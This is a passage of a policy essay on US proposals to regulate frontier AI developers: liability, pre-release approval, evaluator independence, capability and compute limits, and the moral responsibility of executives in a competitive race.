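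A liability law also needs a clear standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a regulatory blueprint that states liability for severe harms as a single principle. Whether that principle had any force would depend on details a court would need to know, such as how careful a developer had to be. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively to hold AI companies liable.

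Disclosure changes little at a company whose founders control the votes. Ownership structures such as Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation offer some protection against impatient investors, but not against competitors.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, unlike an earlier Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

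| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Distinctive measures | Cause it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Carelessness or false beliefs that outside scrutiny could correct |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval before any advanced model's release | Competition to release models |
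| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, liability for harm to third parties | Competition to develop models, and investor pressure |

The sponsors don't describe their bills in these terms, and each bill would affect several causes, but Schiff's reasoning comes close to the structural account. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that the law must require them at every company. Monitors at one company would do little to restrain a rival that refused them.

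Rep. Sara Jacobs seems less willing to trust the companies' leaders. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she says that "no industry gets to police itself" and that safety should never depend on a company's promise. This is a good reason for a law whether leaders break their promises because of ambition, competition or pressure from investors.

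As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills limits founders' voting power or makes chief executives easier to fire. The bills' sponsors may think it is enough to control what ambitious people can do, or they may regard company voting rules as a matter for shareholders and state law.

The SAFE AI Act would grant the broadest powers and is the only proposal with formal support from both parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than Amodei thought it might take for a dangerous group of AI agents to become possible. The bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so its effectiveness would depend largely on whether officials recognised the danger in time.

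### Measures that work under several explanations

Richardson's arms race equation shows why some remedies are safer when the cause of a race is uncertain. Suppose two pairs of companies, all with the same cost of effort (*a* = 1), have settled at an effort of 25. In the first pair, each company has an inner drive of 10 (*g* = 10) and reacts strongly to its rival (*k* = 0.6). In the second pair, each company has an inner drive of 25 and ignores its rival. An agreement that removed all reaction would cut the first pair's effort by 60 percent and have no effect on the second pair. A rule that made effort more costly, raising *a* to 1.4, would cut the first pair's effort by half and the second pair's by about 29 percent.

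Compulsory approval before release is the clearest example of such a rule. A company in a trap could test more without falling behind, because its rivals would have to pass the same tests. An ambitious founder or a believer in speed could not overrule the regulator, and managers could tell investors that the testing was legally required.

Critics object to the delay. David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both could be right, depending on how many people the regulator employs. If the regulator can properly test ten models a year and five companies each submit four, it must delay half of them, test them all superficially or hire more staff. The Institute for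 Security and Technology says an approval requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would enforce it.

Who does the testing also matters. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but auditors may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. Karpf argues that evaluators inside Anthropic would either be paid by people deeply invested in the company or earn much less than the employees beside them and eventually apply for their jobs. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. Bank supervisors also work inside banks, but the government requires them to be there and can impose large fines. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could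 be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

Companies also try to influence the rules. In June, when Amodei called for compulsory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and safety advocates complained that it was too weak. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous release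 legally harder to stop than it already was. A large company can benefit from strict rules because it can afford to comply, but it can also benefit from weak rules if they protect it from stricter ones later.

Requiring approval only before release would also leave a company free to keep a model private and use it to develop the next one. The SAFE AI Act would therefore have evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also allow CAISI to make companies set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on inputs such as computing power. These limits would directly restrict the speed of development, whatever causes companies to race.

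Limits on computing power are easier to check, but companies can often get more from the same chips by improving their methods. Limits on capabilities require a reliable way to measure those capabilities. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate bill described by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, would help by having CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their own successors.

Who gained from the limit would depend on its form. Suppose a law let each company double its models' capability once a year. A leader at 100 and a follower at 80 would reach 400 and 320 after two years, and the follower could never catch up while the leader used its full allowance. A single ceiling for all companies that rose on a fixed schedule would let the follower catch up, but the leader would oppose it. The ceiling would also remove much of the reward for moving fast, since a company that reached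 it early would have to wait.

Any limit on speed would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument that slowing AI could also slow safety work, because alignment research depends partly on having more capable models to study. An American law would not stop Chinese companies from developing models in China. The case for a limit is therefore strongest if safety researchers have plenty to learn from existing models, as Amodei now believes, and if governments can negotiate similar limits abroad.

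### Responsibility inside a trap

Even if competition forces companies to race, the people who run them have a much weaker excuse than a bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint. An AI executive who slows down risks losing market share, a job or a fortune, rather than their life. Many executives also chose to enter the race. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, denies the defence of duress to people who recklessly put themselves where someone was likely to threaten them. Similarly, founders who started a company to beat Google could expect Google to compete.

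Executives often add that someone worse would take their place. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams thought George had to consider what he himself would be doing as well as the consequences. Someone who disagrees with Williams could think George should accept, but George's excuse would then apply only if he worked more slowly or carefully than the other chemist would. Likewise, an AI founder who enters the race to make it safer has to work more slowly or carefully than whoever would otherwise take their place.

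A person can also be responsible for something that would have happened anyway. Suppose two people independently poison a man's drink, each with a fatal dose. Neither is excused because the other's poison would have killed him. The substitution test therefore helps in choosing a remedy, but it doesn't show whether a founder acted wrongly.

A company is responsible for at least the danger it adds. If its entry raises the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it adds about 80 million expected deaths. Competitors' behaviour may explain why the company entered, but it does not make those deaths unimportant. If its entry lowers the risk, as Anthropic's leaders believe theirs does, the company has a real defence, but that defence depends on a prediction the company has an enormous financial interest in believing.

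People in a trap can still take steps that do them little harm, such as telling the truth about the danger, accepting inspections and protecting employees who raise concerns. They should also support rules that would let everyone slow down. A company loses much of its excuse for racing if it says only a common rule can stop it, then lobbies to weaken that rule. If Hashim is right about Anthropic's draft bill, this criticism applies to Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", and a company can honestly believe that a stricter bill would be worse or would never pass.

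Responsibility also extends beyond the companies. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people whose ordinary actions sustain an unjust structure share a duty to change it, even if none of them is to blame. Those with more power to change it have a greater duty. A chief executive or large investor therefore has a greater duty than a new engineer. Lawmakers may have the greatest duty, because they can make every company in their country slow down at once.
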